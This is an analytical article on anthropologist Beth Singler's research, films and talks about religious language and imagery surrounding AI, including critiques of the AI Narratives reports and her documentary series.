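# Beth Singler's talks, films and media work on AI and religion

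## Who Beth Singler is and what she argues about AI and religion

Beth Singler is a British anthropologist at the University of Zurich who studies how people talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in religious terms, as a god, a saviour or the end of the world. She mainly uses digital ethnography, which means studying communities by observing and taking part in their life online. Since 2016 she has also presented the subject to general audiences through short films, festival talks, radio programmes and press interviews. The argument she makes in them is easiest to follow from a 2017 essay and two studies from 2020.

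Before she turned to AI, Singler spent years studying groups that build something like a religion out of materials from outside any church. In her CV, she lists a degree in theology and religious studies from Pembroke College, Cambridge (1999–2002), where she wrote a thesis on modern pagan witchcraft as an invented religion. For the next eight years she worked in London as a freelance script editor and took temporary office jobs. She returned to Pembroke in 2010, wrote a master's thesis on the "pro-ana" movement, whose members embrace anorexia, and in 2016 finished a doctorate on the Indigo Children. New Age believers use that name for children, and some adults, whom they consider a more evolved and spiritually gifted kind of human. On her website, *AI and Us*, Singler notes that the idea borrows the language of science and evolution as well as that of spirituality.

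In February 2016 she joined the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge to work on a research project about human identity and "nearly human" machines. She did fieldwork among AI technologists and made her first short films there. She held a research fellowship in AI at Homerton College, Cambridge, from 2018 to 2022, and the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists her as an associate fellow. She has been assistant professor in digital religion(s) at Zurich since October 2022.

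### The 2017 essay

Singler set out her case for general readers in *fAIth* (2017), an essay for the online magazine Aeon. She observes that many people in AI are dismissive of clergy, yet they and the journalists who write about them often use religious language. Her examples include AI "oracles", technology "evangelists" and loose talk of angels, gods and the apocalypse. The website RealClearReligion reprinted this passage as *The Language of Transhumanists Is Eerily Religious. Why?* (2017). Her main example is Ray Kurzweil, an executive at Google, whom the media call a prophet, sometimes of superintelligence and sometimes of doom. Kurzweil became known for predicting the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence improves itself beyond human understanding or control. He is also a leading figure in transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to overcome human limits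 such as ageing and death. As Singler explains his forecast, humans will merge with machines at the singularity and so live forever.

Singler partly explains why secular people talk like this through intellectual history, in extracts that also circulate as *Why is the language of transhumanists and religion so similar?* She takes the term orthogenesis from the historian Peter Bowler. It refers to an old theory of evolution in which variation heads towards fixed goals instead of arising at random. She suggests that if the theory is pushed a little further, intention drives change, and humans steer evolution rather than undergo it.

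This way of thinking depends on a linear view of history. Singler contrasts it with an older view, described by Keith Thomas in *Religion and the Decline of Magic*, in which history moves in cycles, people can do no better than emulate the ancients, and inventors recover what was lost. From the sixteenth century on, Europeans began to notice how far their world differed from that of their ancestors, helped by the publication dates in printed books. Knowledge came to look cumulative, which made religion look like a remnant of the past that was due to be replaced.

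Singler then compares the future that AI enthusiasts describe with the religion they think they have left behind. She likens the singularity both to an all-knowing god and to the rapture, the moment of transfiguration at the end of days. Uploading a mind to a computer is an escape from the flesh. She also identifies prophets employed by Google, evangelists in smart suits, and a hell in the form of an eternal computer simulation of suffering.

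The hell probably comes from Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that someone posted to a web forum in 2010. In it, a future superintelligence punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it. In *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2018), Singler considers how it draws on older religious arguments. The title refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the prudent bet given what one stands to lose. The basilisk is one of her better examples because the post caused real anxiety on the forum, similar to religious fear.

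Singler's other points vary in strength. "Evangelist" is an ordinary job title in the software trade, and journalists gave Kurzweil the label of prophet, so those words may be better evidence about marketing and newspapers than about what people in AI believe. The comparison between the singularity and the rapture is Singler's own, and it is loose, since "singularity" in her list stands both for God and for the day of God's coming. Her contrast between cyclical and linear time is also difficult to sustain, because the rapture and the end of days belong to a linear history with an end, as in the transhumanist story. Singler hedges here, writing only that religious worldviews often keep something of the cyclical view. This similarity arguably helps her main claim, because it makes the transhumanist story look more like an inheritance from Christianity than a break with it. Religious language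 about technology has certainly lasted. In *AI apocalypse?*, written for the Associated Press, Fauria (2025) was still asking why that language sounded increasingly religious.

In her academic writing, Singler uses the term "AI apocalypticism" for talk of AI bringing the end of the present world, either by destroying it or by transforming it into a better one. The second half of this definition follows the scholar of religion Robert Geraci, who pointed out in his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI* that the biblical apocalypse is a hopeful event. Kurzweil's promise of eternal life therefore counts as apocalyptic as much as a forecast of human extinction does.

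Singler uses the broader term "entanglement" for the way AI and religion shape each other. In a 2025 chapter with Kristina Eiviler, she explains that she wants to avoid any neat scheme that treats the two as distinct or dismisses either one. She argues mainly against the secularisation thesis, which holds that religion fades as technology and learning advance. She is also wary of the idea that AI has moved into a space God left empty, which readers might easily mistake for her own view. Accepting that idea means conceding that God has gone and treating religion as the product of need alone, which leaves out desire, culture and aesthetics.

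### Posts about a blessing algorithm

For *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), Singler searched Twitter for the title phrase, which people use when their video finds an audience, a music service recommends songs they like, or an app sends them good work. The search found 181 tweets, dated between September 2014 and October 2019. Singler coded them by hand and identified seven types. Nineteen tweets fitted two types, so the right-hand column below adds up to more than 181.

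| Type of tweet | This type only | Including mixed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure of the user's own content | 31 | 40 |
| How well recommendations suit the user | 19 | 29 |
| Success or failure in a gig-economy job | 33 | 36 |
| Abstract ("Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm") | 54 | 55 |
| Specific religious elements | 15 | 26 |
| Negative | 7 | 10 |
| Science fiction references | 3 | 4 |

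The best-known tweet in the collection shows how the coding works. In March 2018 Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, reported that a driver for the ride-hailing firm Lyft had told him, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm". Coleman added that he had an eerie feeling the phrase might catch on. Singler files the tweet under gig work because software assigns passengers to drivers. Drivers cannot see how it decides, and she suggests that this may feed a sense that the algorithm has a will of its own. One user who commented on the tweet was sure the driver was joking but thought at once of dystopian films. Another sketched a short history of the future that started with the driver's remark and ended with V.I.K.I., the computer that turns on humanity in the film *I, Robot*.

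It is a good example, and the whole gig-work category depends on it. Singler notes in a footnote that all 33 tweets in that row were retweets of Coleman's post with comments added. They show how Twitter users reacted to one driver's remark that they had heard second-hand, but they give little idea of how drivers in general talk and none of whether this driver was joking.

Singler learns more from the collection of tweets when she asks how the users think one wins the algorithm's favour. She borrows the question from Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, who asked how anyone could move a god. The tweets contain several answers: with money, by luck, by prayer, by virtue, by being the chosen one, by selling one's soul, or not at all. Money appears in the earliest tweet, whose writer expected the algorithm to bless a chewing-gum company's updates because the company could pay. Singler observes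 that nearly all of these answers are familiar from the history of religion. Some users also wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural. She takes this as a hint that the technology itself encourages people raised among monotheists to think of many gods, because every platform has a different algorithm.

She calls such talk AI deification, by which she means speaking of an AI system as a god, or treating it as one, in jest or in earnest. Jokes count fully under this definition, so the number of instances doesn't measure how many people believe anything. Singler argues that parody can serve a religious function, though she knows most readers will want to dismiss the tweets as parody. The sociologist Max Weber distinguished three sources of legitimacy: charisma, rationality and tradition. In earlier research on Jediism, the religion that grew out of *Star Wars*, Singler had found that online chatter,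 including jokes, can supply tradition. As people refer back to earlier conversations and more people hear of the movement, it gradually acquires a history.

Jediism is what scholars call a new religious movement, a religion of recent origin, and a few such movements now centre on AI. Singler's chief case is the Turing Church, a transhumanist group. Its co-founder Giulio Prisco writes in earnest of finding gods among the stars, building gods, becoming gods and resurrecting the dead by technology. One of his two models of God is a "Sysop", or systems operator, who runs the simulation we live in. Others who have discussed the Sysop reject the comparison with God. The futurist Mitchell Howe, for example, objected that such a system would want no worship, could take no credit for creating the universe and would take orders from mortals. Because people can describe much the same imagined machine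 and disagree about whether to call it God, vocabulary is a poor guide to belief, which is a problem for any study that starts from vocabulary.

The search method adds to the problem, because Singler searched for the word "blessed" and had no comparison group of tweets that complained about algorithms in non-religious language. Only 26 of the 181 tweets contain a religious element beyond the phrase itself. More than half of the abstract tweets were replies to someone's post about content or recommendations, which is a fairly secular setting. English speakers also thank "the parking gods" without believing in them. Singler seems aware of this. When a Brazilian journal published responses to the paper in 2023, she titled her reply "AI Gods, Jeans Gods, and Thrift Gods".

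In one of those responses, *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, the media scholar Giulia Evolvi (2023) reads the paper as an argument that religious metaphor disproves disenchantment, Weber's idea that the modern world loses its magic and mystery. The tweets are too little evidence for that, but they do show that religious phrasing comes readily to people who want to describe a system they depend on and whose workings they cannot see. Singler writes that she is not trying to prove a growing trend, and that only a much larger study offline could show an effect on how people talk. But she also calls the tweets an example of the influence of such ideas "on the general populace", which 181 posts in five years can hardly establish.

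Reed argued that a superintelligent machine might really come to have godlike power. Singler answers that he misses how far such scenarios are themselves products of an apocalyptic culture. She may well be right about where they come from, but their origin does not settle whether they are true or whether AI is dangerous.

### Pictures after Michelangelo

Singler's other 2020 study extends her argument from what people say to the images they look at. She and her colleagues use "AI narrative" to mean any story or portrayal of intelligent machines in fiction, news, advertising or science communication, which includes images. She named one group of pictures the "AI Creation Meme" because they rework Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*, the Sistine Chapel fresco in which God stretches out a finger to give life to the first man. In the new versions, one hand is human and the other belongs to a machine.

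Singler gathered 79 of these images. Google image searches for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching" yielded 76, and she came across three more during the same period, on a European Commission web page, in an episode of *Star Trek: Picard* and on the website of the conspiracy theorist David Icke. Stock-image sellers accounted for 38, and the other 41 came from varied sources, many of them business and technology sites. Singler manually recorded the colours, the backgrounds, the kind of hand and who was on which side. Blue was the dominant colour. The human hands were all white and male, except those of one white woman who appeared twice, the second time in mirror image. Many pictures had a small spark between the fingertips, which is not in Michelangelo's fresco. Singler connects it with *Frankenstein* and the old idea of a spark of life. The machine was on the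 left, where Adam lies in the fresco, in 53 pictures (67%) and on the right, in God's place, in the other 26.

The Commission's picture, one of the 26, illustrated the page of a 52-member expert group that was part of the European plan for AI of April 2018. It shows a human hand on the left and a robot hand on the right, almost touching, in front of blue and grey charts. Read strictly by the fresco, it shows the machine creating the human. Singler considers this reading but rejects it. Outside some religious versions of the simulation idea, she has never met the claim that AI created us, and she thinks the designers placed the hands for looks. This is sensible, but if designers did that in a third of the pictures, they may have done it in the rest, and then the 53 machines in Adam's position don't tell us much about what anyone thinks of AI either. Later in the paper, though, she suggests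 that even an accidental arrangement might affect viewers without their noticing.

Singler is most interested in where the pictures appear. Consultancies, business magazines and policy bodies use imagery from the Book of Genesis although they have no obvious need for it. She takes this as a sign of a "post-secular" society, in which religious symbols keep a place in public life although religious authorities no longer control them. That seems fair, but she also calls such images proof that we cannot live in an entirely secular state, and the evidence for this is thin. One of her two search terms included the word "touching", which favours the pose she was looking for, so the collection cannot show how common the pose is among pictures of AI. She herself presents it only as an indicative sample. Nearly half the images came from stock libraries, so many web editors may also have simply taken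 what the library offered.

Her argument also depends on viewers recognising the fresco and feeling something of its meaning. She relies on a 2018 survey by Emanuela Edwards of 218 visitors to the Sistine Chapel, many of whom responded to the theme of creation. But those visitors had come to see Michelangelo's ceiling. Singler did not survey people who came across the robot hand on a consultancy's website, and they may have seen it as just a picture of two hands.

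## The AI Narratives projects at Cambridge

In 2017 Singler joined a project whose main question was also whether pictures and stories of AI change how people treat the technology. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, ran the project. It grew out of the Society's discussions with the public about machine learning, the kind of AI that learns from data. Four workshops in Cambridge and London, between May 2017 and May 2018, brought together more than 150 experts, including computer scientists, historians, literary scholars, journalists and politicians. In late 2018 the Royal Society published the results in *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which Singler wrote with Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon of the Leverhulme Centre and Claire Craig, Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor of the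 Royal Society.

The report concentrates on the English-speaking West, especially Britain. It is presented as a write-up of the workshops, not a systematic review of research, so many of its causal claims are best read as the opinion of a well-informed group.

### Bodies, extremes and storytellers

Popular stories usually give intelligent machines a human body. The paper traces this idea from the *Iliad*, in which the smith god Hephaestus has golden attendants who can think and speak, through medieval rumours of a bronze head that answered questions, to *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play in which Karel Čapek introduced the word "robot". It offers three explanations. People think of themselves as the most intelligent animals, so they imagine other intelligent beings in their own shape, as they have often done with gods, angels and demons. Fictional machines also tend to do the work of servants or translators,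 and therefore look like the people they replace. Finally, film and television need actors to play the machines. This last explanation is probably the best for modern examples, because the paper's main exceptions, by E. M. Forster, Robert Heinlein and Iain M. Banks, are all prose fiction.

The stories also tend toward extremes of hope or fear, which Cave and Dihal arrange in four pairs. AI might let people live far longer or make them lose their humanity. It might free them from work or make them obsolete, satisfy their desires or estrange them from each other, and defend them or enslave them. Much depends on who has control. One speaker at the first workshop presented a study of more than 100,000 film subtitles, which found that control and its loss recur in films about AI. Cave and Dihal add that writers prefer disasters because a story about a perfect world where nothing goes wrong is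 dull.

Few kinds of people get to tell these stories. Women and people of colour find it harder to get funding and an audience, and studios finance films that resemble earlier successes. One example given of the result is *Ex Machina* (2014), in which a man who is no expert judges whether a female robot has human-like intelligence. Another character has picked him because he will find her attractive.

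The authors worry most about the gap between such stories and the technology. Inflated hopes can create a research funding bubble that damages public confidence when it bursts. What they call "false fears" can lead governments to over-regulate AI or spend time on rules nobody will need. These fears can also distract people from biased automated decisions, loss of privacy and fragile digital infrastructure, which are harder to turn into a gripping story. The stories may influence policymakers directly or through voters.

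This is plausible, but in 2018 there was little evidence for it. The authors' list of future research includes a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers and an analysis of ten years of press coverage, so they had yet to measure two of the main links in the argument. The existing findings were mixed. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites a survey by Cave and others in which most of eight common AI stories caused British respondents more concern than excitement. It also cites an analysis of the *New York Times* and related material, which found that coverage of AI had been more often optimistic than pessimistic. One American newspaper is weak evidence about the British press, but the contrast suggests that people can worry about AI even when press coverage is not mostly pessimistic.

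### Nuclear power, GM crops and climate change

The second workshop looked for lessons in earlier arguments about technology. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, promised that nuclear power would be "too cheap to meter", and critics of the industry were still quoting him decades later. Images of mushroom clouds and fear of radiation also influenced policy. Some participants thought this fear had partly helped, because it made people in the industry build safety into their culture. One of the lessons drawn for AI was that extreme fear can get researchers and regulators to consider safety early. In a related post for the Royal Society, written while the project was under way, the policy adviser Susannah Odell recommended that developers plan for worst-case accidents to reduce future risk.

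The debate about genetically modified (GM) crops went differently. Arguments about safety became mixed up with anger at multinational companies and the legacy of colonialism, and people asked who would profit. The authors see a similar danger for AI, since many people already fear that a few companies or countries will control it. They also take a lesson about language from climate change. Scientists give terms such as "low confidence" a technical meaning that other people don't share, and talk of effects decades away can leave the public feeling powerless or uninterested.

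These accounts come from leading participants in the debates, including scientists in the fields concerned. They are useful as testimony, but they can't show what would have happened if people had told different stories. The accidents at Windscale and Chernobyl gave the public reasons to fear nuclear power that had nothing to do with narrative. The nuclear case is also awkward for the rest of the report, because a fear that looks exaggerated may still make a technology safer.

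The authors consider it neither possible nor desirable to control what the public hears about AI. They advise communicators to be open about uncertainty, find a wider range of authors and images, and create more occasions for public discussion. They say familiar films can draw people to more accurate accounts, and cite Singler's short documentaries on this point.

### Singler's part in the work

Singler spoke at the first and third workshops. On 23 January 2018 she gave a talk on AI and film at a Cambridge seminar, where Cave spoke on hopes and fears, Dillon on gender and Dihal on personhood. The report's sections are unsigned, so it is impossible to tell which arguments are hers. Her subject, AI and religion, hardly appears in it. Gods and angels come up in its explanation of why robots look human, but the passages on missing voices deal mainly with gender and race and leave out religious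 believers.

Other researchers were mainly responsible for the project's wider influence. The University of Cambridge's *AI narratives*, an account of the project's effects on policy and culture, names Dillon and Dihal as the researchers and does not mention Singler. The collaborations with Boeing and UNESCO that it lists are therefore poor evidence of what her public work achieved.

Singler writes in her CV that she "gave evidence" to the House of Lords committee on AI in November 2017 and that its final report cites her research and films. That report, *AI in the UK* (2018), describes a less formal occasion. Six members of the committee visited Cambridge on 16 November and ended the day with short presentations at the Leverhulme Centre. Dillon told them that the real issue was not malevolent machines but systems that were incompetent or whose values did not match society's. Dihal discussed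 Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which still shape thinking about robots although his stories are mostly about how the laws fail. Singler then described three short films and the accompanying surveys, which her team used to collect figures on public opinion. The committee's note of the visit, in an appendix, names the films but gives none of the figures.

In the main text, the peers largely agree with the AI Narratives researchers, writing that many hopes and fears about AI are "out of kilter with reality" and that the real risks are "far more mundane". However, the chapter on public attitudes is based on other people's submissions. Those who blamed Hollywood and the press included the computer scientist Toby Walsh and Will Slocombe of the University of Liverpool, who had spoken at the first AI Narratives workshop. Other witnesses, such as Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič, accused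 scientists of exaggerating AI's potential in order to win grants. The project's ideas may therefore have reached the committee by more than one route, and Singler's presentation was a small part of what it heard.

Her clearest individual contribution to the project is a chapter on AI as the child of human parents in *AI Narratives: A History of Imaginative Thinking about Intelligent Machines* (2020), edited by Cave, Dihal and Dillon. She had already written about the theme in a 2019 chapter on the film *Blade Runner 2049*. The theme fits the project's interest in control, because parents expect to lose control of a child and hope to pass on their values first, whereas a master whose servant breaks free has failed. The comparison can mislead, because even a machine with a similar upbringing would lack the human body and feelings that a child inherits.

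The Faith and AI project, which Singler co-founded in May 2017, was closer to her own field. Until June 2019 it held workshops at St George's House, Windsor Castle, where leaders from various faiths discussed the ethics of AI and its social effects. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence justifies the project by saying that conversations about AI often leave out religious communities and so risk ignoring a central part of many people's moral outlook. This is a good reason, and the method avoids a weakness of her study of "blessed by the algorithm" tweets, where it can be hard to tell whether people are joking about religion. However, faith leaders may think differently from ordinary members of their faiths.

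The successor project, Global AI Narratives, extended the research beyond the English-speaking West. Singler co-wrote the application and was a co-investigator from September 2018 to June 2019. The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company Google DeepMind provided £300,000. Japan was the obvious comparison. *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's press release for the first report, uses the hyper-aggressive Terminator to represent Western stories and Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat, to represent Japanese ones. But Japanese fiction usually gives AI a body too, as the report acknowledges, so the stories differ more in whether the machine is a friend.

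As an AI developer, DeepMind has an interest in what the public fears, though its funding doesn't show that the research was biased. The 2018 report had recommended research into who benefits from particular stories.

### Whether the fears were false

The argument about false fears depends on a forecast. The authors write that popular stories concern either a very small part of current AI research or things that are "decades if not centuries" away. They add, in the section on climate change, that human-like AI may never be possible. The Lords committee also saw "little to no progress" towards artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

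*Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a post published by The Entrepreneurs Network the day after the Lords report came out, complained that the peers had brushed aside superintelligent machines and cited the physicist Stephen Hawking as someone who took the danger seriously. Citing Hawking does little to show when such machines will arrive. The AI Narratives researchers did know of his views, and they quote a 2014 article by Hawking and three other scientists as an example of high hopes for AI, although its headline was about whether we were taking AI seriously enough.

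Eight years later, much of the forecast has proved wrong. In late 2026 general-purpose AI systems converse on almost any subject, write software and carry out long tasks on their own, and they have solved mathematical problems that had defeated experts for decades. In 2018 machines that could hold a conversation and do intellectual work belonged mostly to science fiction, though whether today's systems have human-like intelligence is debatable. Two of the report's four extreme fears, that machines will make workers obsolete and that people will turn to them instead of each other, now apply to products on sale. Other predictions remain remote, as nobody can upload a mind or cure ageing and machines have not risen up against humanity.

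The fear of an uprising is the hardest to judge, because the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't tell us how likely one is. The report's wording makes this harder because it doesn't distinguish false fears from fears about things that are far off. A danger thirty years away can be real, and the nuclear example suggests that worrying early has some value. The report also asks communicators to consider how confident they can be about each aspect of AI, but it doesn't qualify its own "decades if not centuries" in this way.

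British politicians kept using the argument for years. Research Live (2024) quoted Baroness Stowell, the chair of another Lords committee, who warned against missing AI's opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks". In March 2024, the Lords heard that films such as *The Terminator* had spread fear among a generation of engineers and computer scientists, according to LBC's *Hollywood has ‘helped to fan flames of fear about AI’, peers hear* (2024).

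By January 2026 the House was debating superintelligent AI in its own right. In the transcript published by Westminster Brief, one speaker says it could bring immense benefit or catastrophe for humanity. The speaker calls a moratorium highly desirable but doubts one is possible in the short term, because the United States would not cooperate under President Trump. During questions a few days earlier, also published by Westminster Brief, another member pointed out that many of those responsible for developing AI had repeatedly asked for tighter controls. These statements don't prove that the danger is great, but it is hard to attribute the concern to Hollywood when the people asking for controls include those who build the systems.

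The report's criticism of humanoid images has lasted better. Most of the AI that people use has no body, and a picture of a metal skeleton won't help anyone understand a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Dillon's remark to the peers also holds up. A system can do harm without malice, through incompetence or the wrong values, and the harm can grow with the system's abilities. So one can agree that the killer robot is a bad guide to the risks of AI without believing that powerful AI is a long way off.

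The problems the paper highlighted, such as bias, privacy and the power of a few companies, also remain. But the paper was wrong to treat attention to distant dangers mainly as a distraction from them.

The public's images of AI also seem more varied now than the ones the authors complained about. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of metaphors from members of the public, includes comparisons with tools, trusted professors, a tsunami and the magic mirror in *Snow White*. Robots still appear, but one person called AI a grave robber that steals from others and passes off the output as its own. That complaint is about how companies build AI today, the kind of issue the authors had wanted the public to discuss.

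## Documentary films and festival talks

The films Singler described to the Lords committee belong to a series of four that she made in Cambridge between 2016 and 2019. The four films deal in turn with pain, companionship, ethics and consciousness in machines. Her collaborators were Colin Ramsay and James Uren of Little Dragon Films, a Cambridge company. The films are free to watch on the university's YouTube channel.

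### Pain in the Machine

The first film, *Pain in the Machine*, came out of Cambridge Shorts, a scheme that paired biomedical researchers with colleagues from the arts, humanities and social sciences. According to a University of Cambridge preview of one of her talks, Singler met Ewan St John Smith, who leads a research group on pain, at an event run like speed dating. They met Ramsay and Uren at a second event. The grant was £4,000, according to Singler's CV, and came from the scheme and the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity. The 12-minute film came out on 31 October 2016.

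The film opens with a woman who loses patience with her robot vacuum cleaner and kicks it down the stairs. In an interview, the Faraday Institute's *Pain in the Machine*, Singler explained that the kick leads to the question of how pain works in the human body and whether anything similar could happen in a machine. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and ethicists then debate whether it should.

Both questions depend on what counts as pain. *Pain in the machine*, the University of Cambridge's page introducing the film, contrasts a reflex with a feeling. Lift doors already avoid closing on people's fingers, and cars can detect an obstacle, but neither has the emotional side of pain. If pain means only detecting damage and pulling away, engineers can build it, and there is little moral reason not to. Giving a robot the capacity to suffer is much harder to justify, unless the useful reflex won't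 work without it. Some experts in the film believe the emotional side is intrinsic to pain. Singler's answer in the interview was "we don't know".

*Why Robots Need to Feel Pain*, Motherboard's review of the film, quotes two of the speakers. Ben Seymour, a Cambridge neuroscientist, says that some people consider pain the pinnacle of consciousness because we are most in touch with ourselves as mortal when we feel it. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, says that humans seem to be no different from very complex machines made of biological material, so we might build machines that feel pain or even have experiences we can't imagine. Her argument works only if the right kind of complexity is enough to produce feeling. A living body may also be necessary. Seymour's remark suggests this, since a robot that someone can repair or copy is not mortal in the way a person is.

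The film mixes these interviews with clips from science fiction. In one, from *The Simpsons*, a burning android runs out of a laboratory asking why it was programmed to feel pain. The joke is also the film's ethical question, because someone must have decided to build the android that way. Singler told the university that people often first encounter a technology through such clips. She also complained that science fiction needs conflict to drive its plots, so it offers utopia or dystopia and misses "the complexities in the middle". In the film, she tries to use the clips to bring people to a calmer discussion, as the 2018 Royal Society report later recommended.

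Her own interest was in how people respond to robots. Boston Dynamics had released footage of its staff shoving prototypes, and viewers reacted as if the robots were suffering. Singler pointed out that nothing in those robots could even remotely be called pain. She expected that nobody would be able to prove whether a machine feels what humans feel, but that people would still infer pain, especially if a machine told them it was in pain. This was a good forecast. Chatbots can now say they are in pain, but they learned to do so from text in which people describe their own pain, so the statement is weak evidence that they feel anything.

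In the same interview she said she was "not so worried about anthropomorphism", or seeing human qualities in nonhuman things. She was more concerned that people would still treat machines as objects once the machines had human-level intelligence. She compared this with the mistreatment of animals and with Western attitudes to cultures that Europeans presumed to be less intelligent. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a machine might be highly intelligent without being able to suffer. The main reason not to hurt an animal is that it can suffer, which we infer largely from its having a nervous system like ours.

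In November 2017 the film won Best Research Film of the Year from the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), a British public funder. The ceremony was held at BAFTA in London, according to the company's announcement, Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films wins 'Best Research Film of the Year'*. Singler (2017) wrote when the film was shortlisted that there had been hundreds of entries in five categories. The judges looked for creative storytelling that showed why arts and humanities research matters. The prize was £2,000 towards another film, half the original grant.

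The award is good evidence of the film's quality, but not of its effect on viewers. In *Pain in the Machine on Youtube* (2016), Singler counted 6,337 views in the first ten days. The total reached nearly 12,000 by the end of that year and 17,000 by the time of the shortlist, so most of the first year's audience came early. Some people also saw it at public screenings and in schools. The YouTube page linked to a survey that asked viewers who they were, whether they had learned anything and what the film had left out. Singler accepted that many viewers would not fill it in. Those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most people, so the survey is more useful for improving the next film than for measuring public opinion.

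### Three more films

The feedback was good, so the Faraday Institute paid for three more films. The Leverhulme Centre, the Economic and Social Research Council and the chip designer Arm also supported the series.

*Friend in the Machine*, released in November 2017, is about companion robots. Singler (2017) asks whether a robot can be a true friend and whether we are lonely enough to want one. The film company's notice on Cambridge Network also mentions the problem of caring for an ageing population with fewer resources. That problem is partly about public spending, and a robot may seem a better friend to someone who would otherwise have no one.

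The third film, *Good in the Machine* (July 2018), is about making AI ethical and using it ethically. Cambridge Network's *Little Dragon Films proudly presents third documentary film about AI* lists among the film's speakers the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his warnings about superintelligence. The film was intended for a "tech-savvy general public" and was entered in a large Australian science film festival, whose page for *Good in the machine* (2019) credits Singler as a co-writer.

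*Ghost in the Machine* (March 2019) returns to the problem underlying the first film. Singler asks whether AI could ever be conscious, whether anyone could prove it and what would follow for society. According to Cambridge Network's *DragonLight Films proudly presents fourth documentary film about AI* (2019), the speakers include Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, and the philosophers Anders Sandberg and Karina Vold. The film company had changed its name by then.

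Singler's CV mentions interviews with theologians, but the publicity for the four films barely mentions religion. The films are mainly introductions to the ethics of machines. She made her argument about religious language elsewhere, in the Aeon essay and the 2020 studies.

### Hay and Cheltenham

The Hay Festival, a literary festival in Wales, chose Singler as one of 30 thinkers to watch in 2017, and on 28 May she showed the first film there and spoke about it. According to the festival's abstract, *Could and Should Robots Feel Pain?* (2017) addressed the question of what sort of experiences human-like machines should have, and what our answer shows about us.

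Singler explained her thinking more fully in the university's preview. She likened talk about technology to the end of days, as in the Aeon essay, and said that a machine doesn't have to look human for people to form a relationship with it. Her example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which had inspired fan art. She also warned that AI might replace "the mental jobs that we still want to do", and that people who have long defined themselves by what they do may need another way to think about themselves. At Hay she seems to have treated human obsolescence as something to prepare for, whereas the Royal Society report she co-wrote the following year placed it among the extreme fears found in popular stories.

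Two weeks later she appeared at the Cheltenham Science Festival with Shanahan, in a session about how engineers build intelligence and how closely robots' thinking might resemble ours. She returned in June 2018 for a screening of *Pain in the Machine* and a discussion with Shanahan, who was by then also at Google DeepMind, and Barry Smith of the University of London. The AHRC sponsored the event to celebrate the award. The notice on Singler's events page lists the speakers but not what they said. Her acquaintance with Shanahan led to a paper they wrote together in 2024 about conversations with chatbots on existential subjects.

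### Robomorphisation

In June 2019 Singler took part in a panel called "Robomorphisation & The Retrofit Human" at CogX, a London festival of AI and new technology. Only the panel's title survives, but she has explained elsewhere that robomorphisation means treating humans as if they were machines, the reverse of anthropomorphism. She was already using a version of the word before the Hay Festival in 2017. Her example then was the plan by Elon Musk's company Neuralink to connect brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI.

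Singler gave a more ordinary example in an interview with Tomorrow Unlocked. Some employers use facial recognition software in video interviews, so applicants try to smile more. They are adapting to how they think the software rates them, and she asked whether people then become "a human simulation" in response to AI. Applicants smile at human interviewers too, but a human interviewer may notice that the smile is forced, or ask another question, while someone facing the software usually has to guess what it measures.

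In MediaCat's *AI and The Human Narrative*, Singler applies the idea to institutions. When the pandemic stopped A-level exams, the main school-leaving exams in England, an algorithm helped set grades, and students got lower grades if their school had done badly in the past. She also cites Amazon workers who had to fit in with robotic picking and packing systems and went on strike with banners reading "I am not a robot".

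The A-level case is serious, but it isn't clear that the machine is the problem. A teacher who expects little of pupils from a poor school makes the same mistake without any software. Singler largely accepts this when she says that assumptions about class and economics shaped the algorithm. Comparing people to machines is also an old habit. Thomas Hobbes described the heart as a spring and the joints as wheels in the seventeenth century. The term also covers a wide range of things, from a job applicant's smile to a brain implant. It even seems to apply to Halina's remark in *Pain in the Machine* that humans are very complex machines. But Halina was describing what people are made of, and someone can agree with her and still object to grading a student by her school's record. Singler's concern is better described as the loss of what she calls human "messiness" when a system considers only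 what it can count.

### CogX 2021

Singler had two sessions at CogX in June 2021. She chaired a panel on existential threats, which the computer security company Avast described in *Fighting Unpredictable Existential Threats* (2021). The speakers were Avast's security chief, Jaya Baloo; Robert Hercock of BT Security; and Clarissa Rios Rojas of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The account doesn't mention Singler, so it doesn't show her own views or how she steered the discussion.

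An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future. Much of the panel was about smaller risks. Baloo discussed the ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline, which led to petrol shortages in the United States, and the SolarWinds attacks on government agencies and companies. These attacks did a lot of damage but didn't threaten human survival. They are perhaps more relevant as examples of how hard it is to predict failures in systems whose connections nobody fully understands. Rios Rojas complained that running one McDonald's restaurant costs more than the world spends evaluating any of the threats her centre studies.

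Hercock's contribution was closest to Singler's subject. He recalled that scientists and policymakers had trusted each other when countries banned the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and said that this trust had since eroded. One of his remedies was to storyboard different scenarios to help people grasp long-term risks, because they found these too easy to ignore. The AI Narratives researchers, by contrast, had mostly worried that stories would make people too afraid of such risks.

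Singler also interviewed Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who campaigns on the risks of AI. No record of the session survives except its title, "Why Democracy Needs an Algorithm".

### Religious and professional audiences

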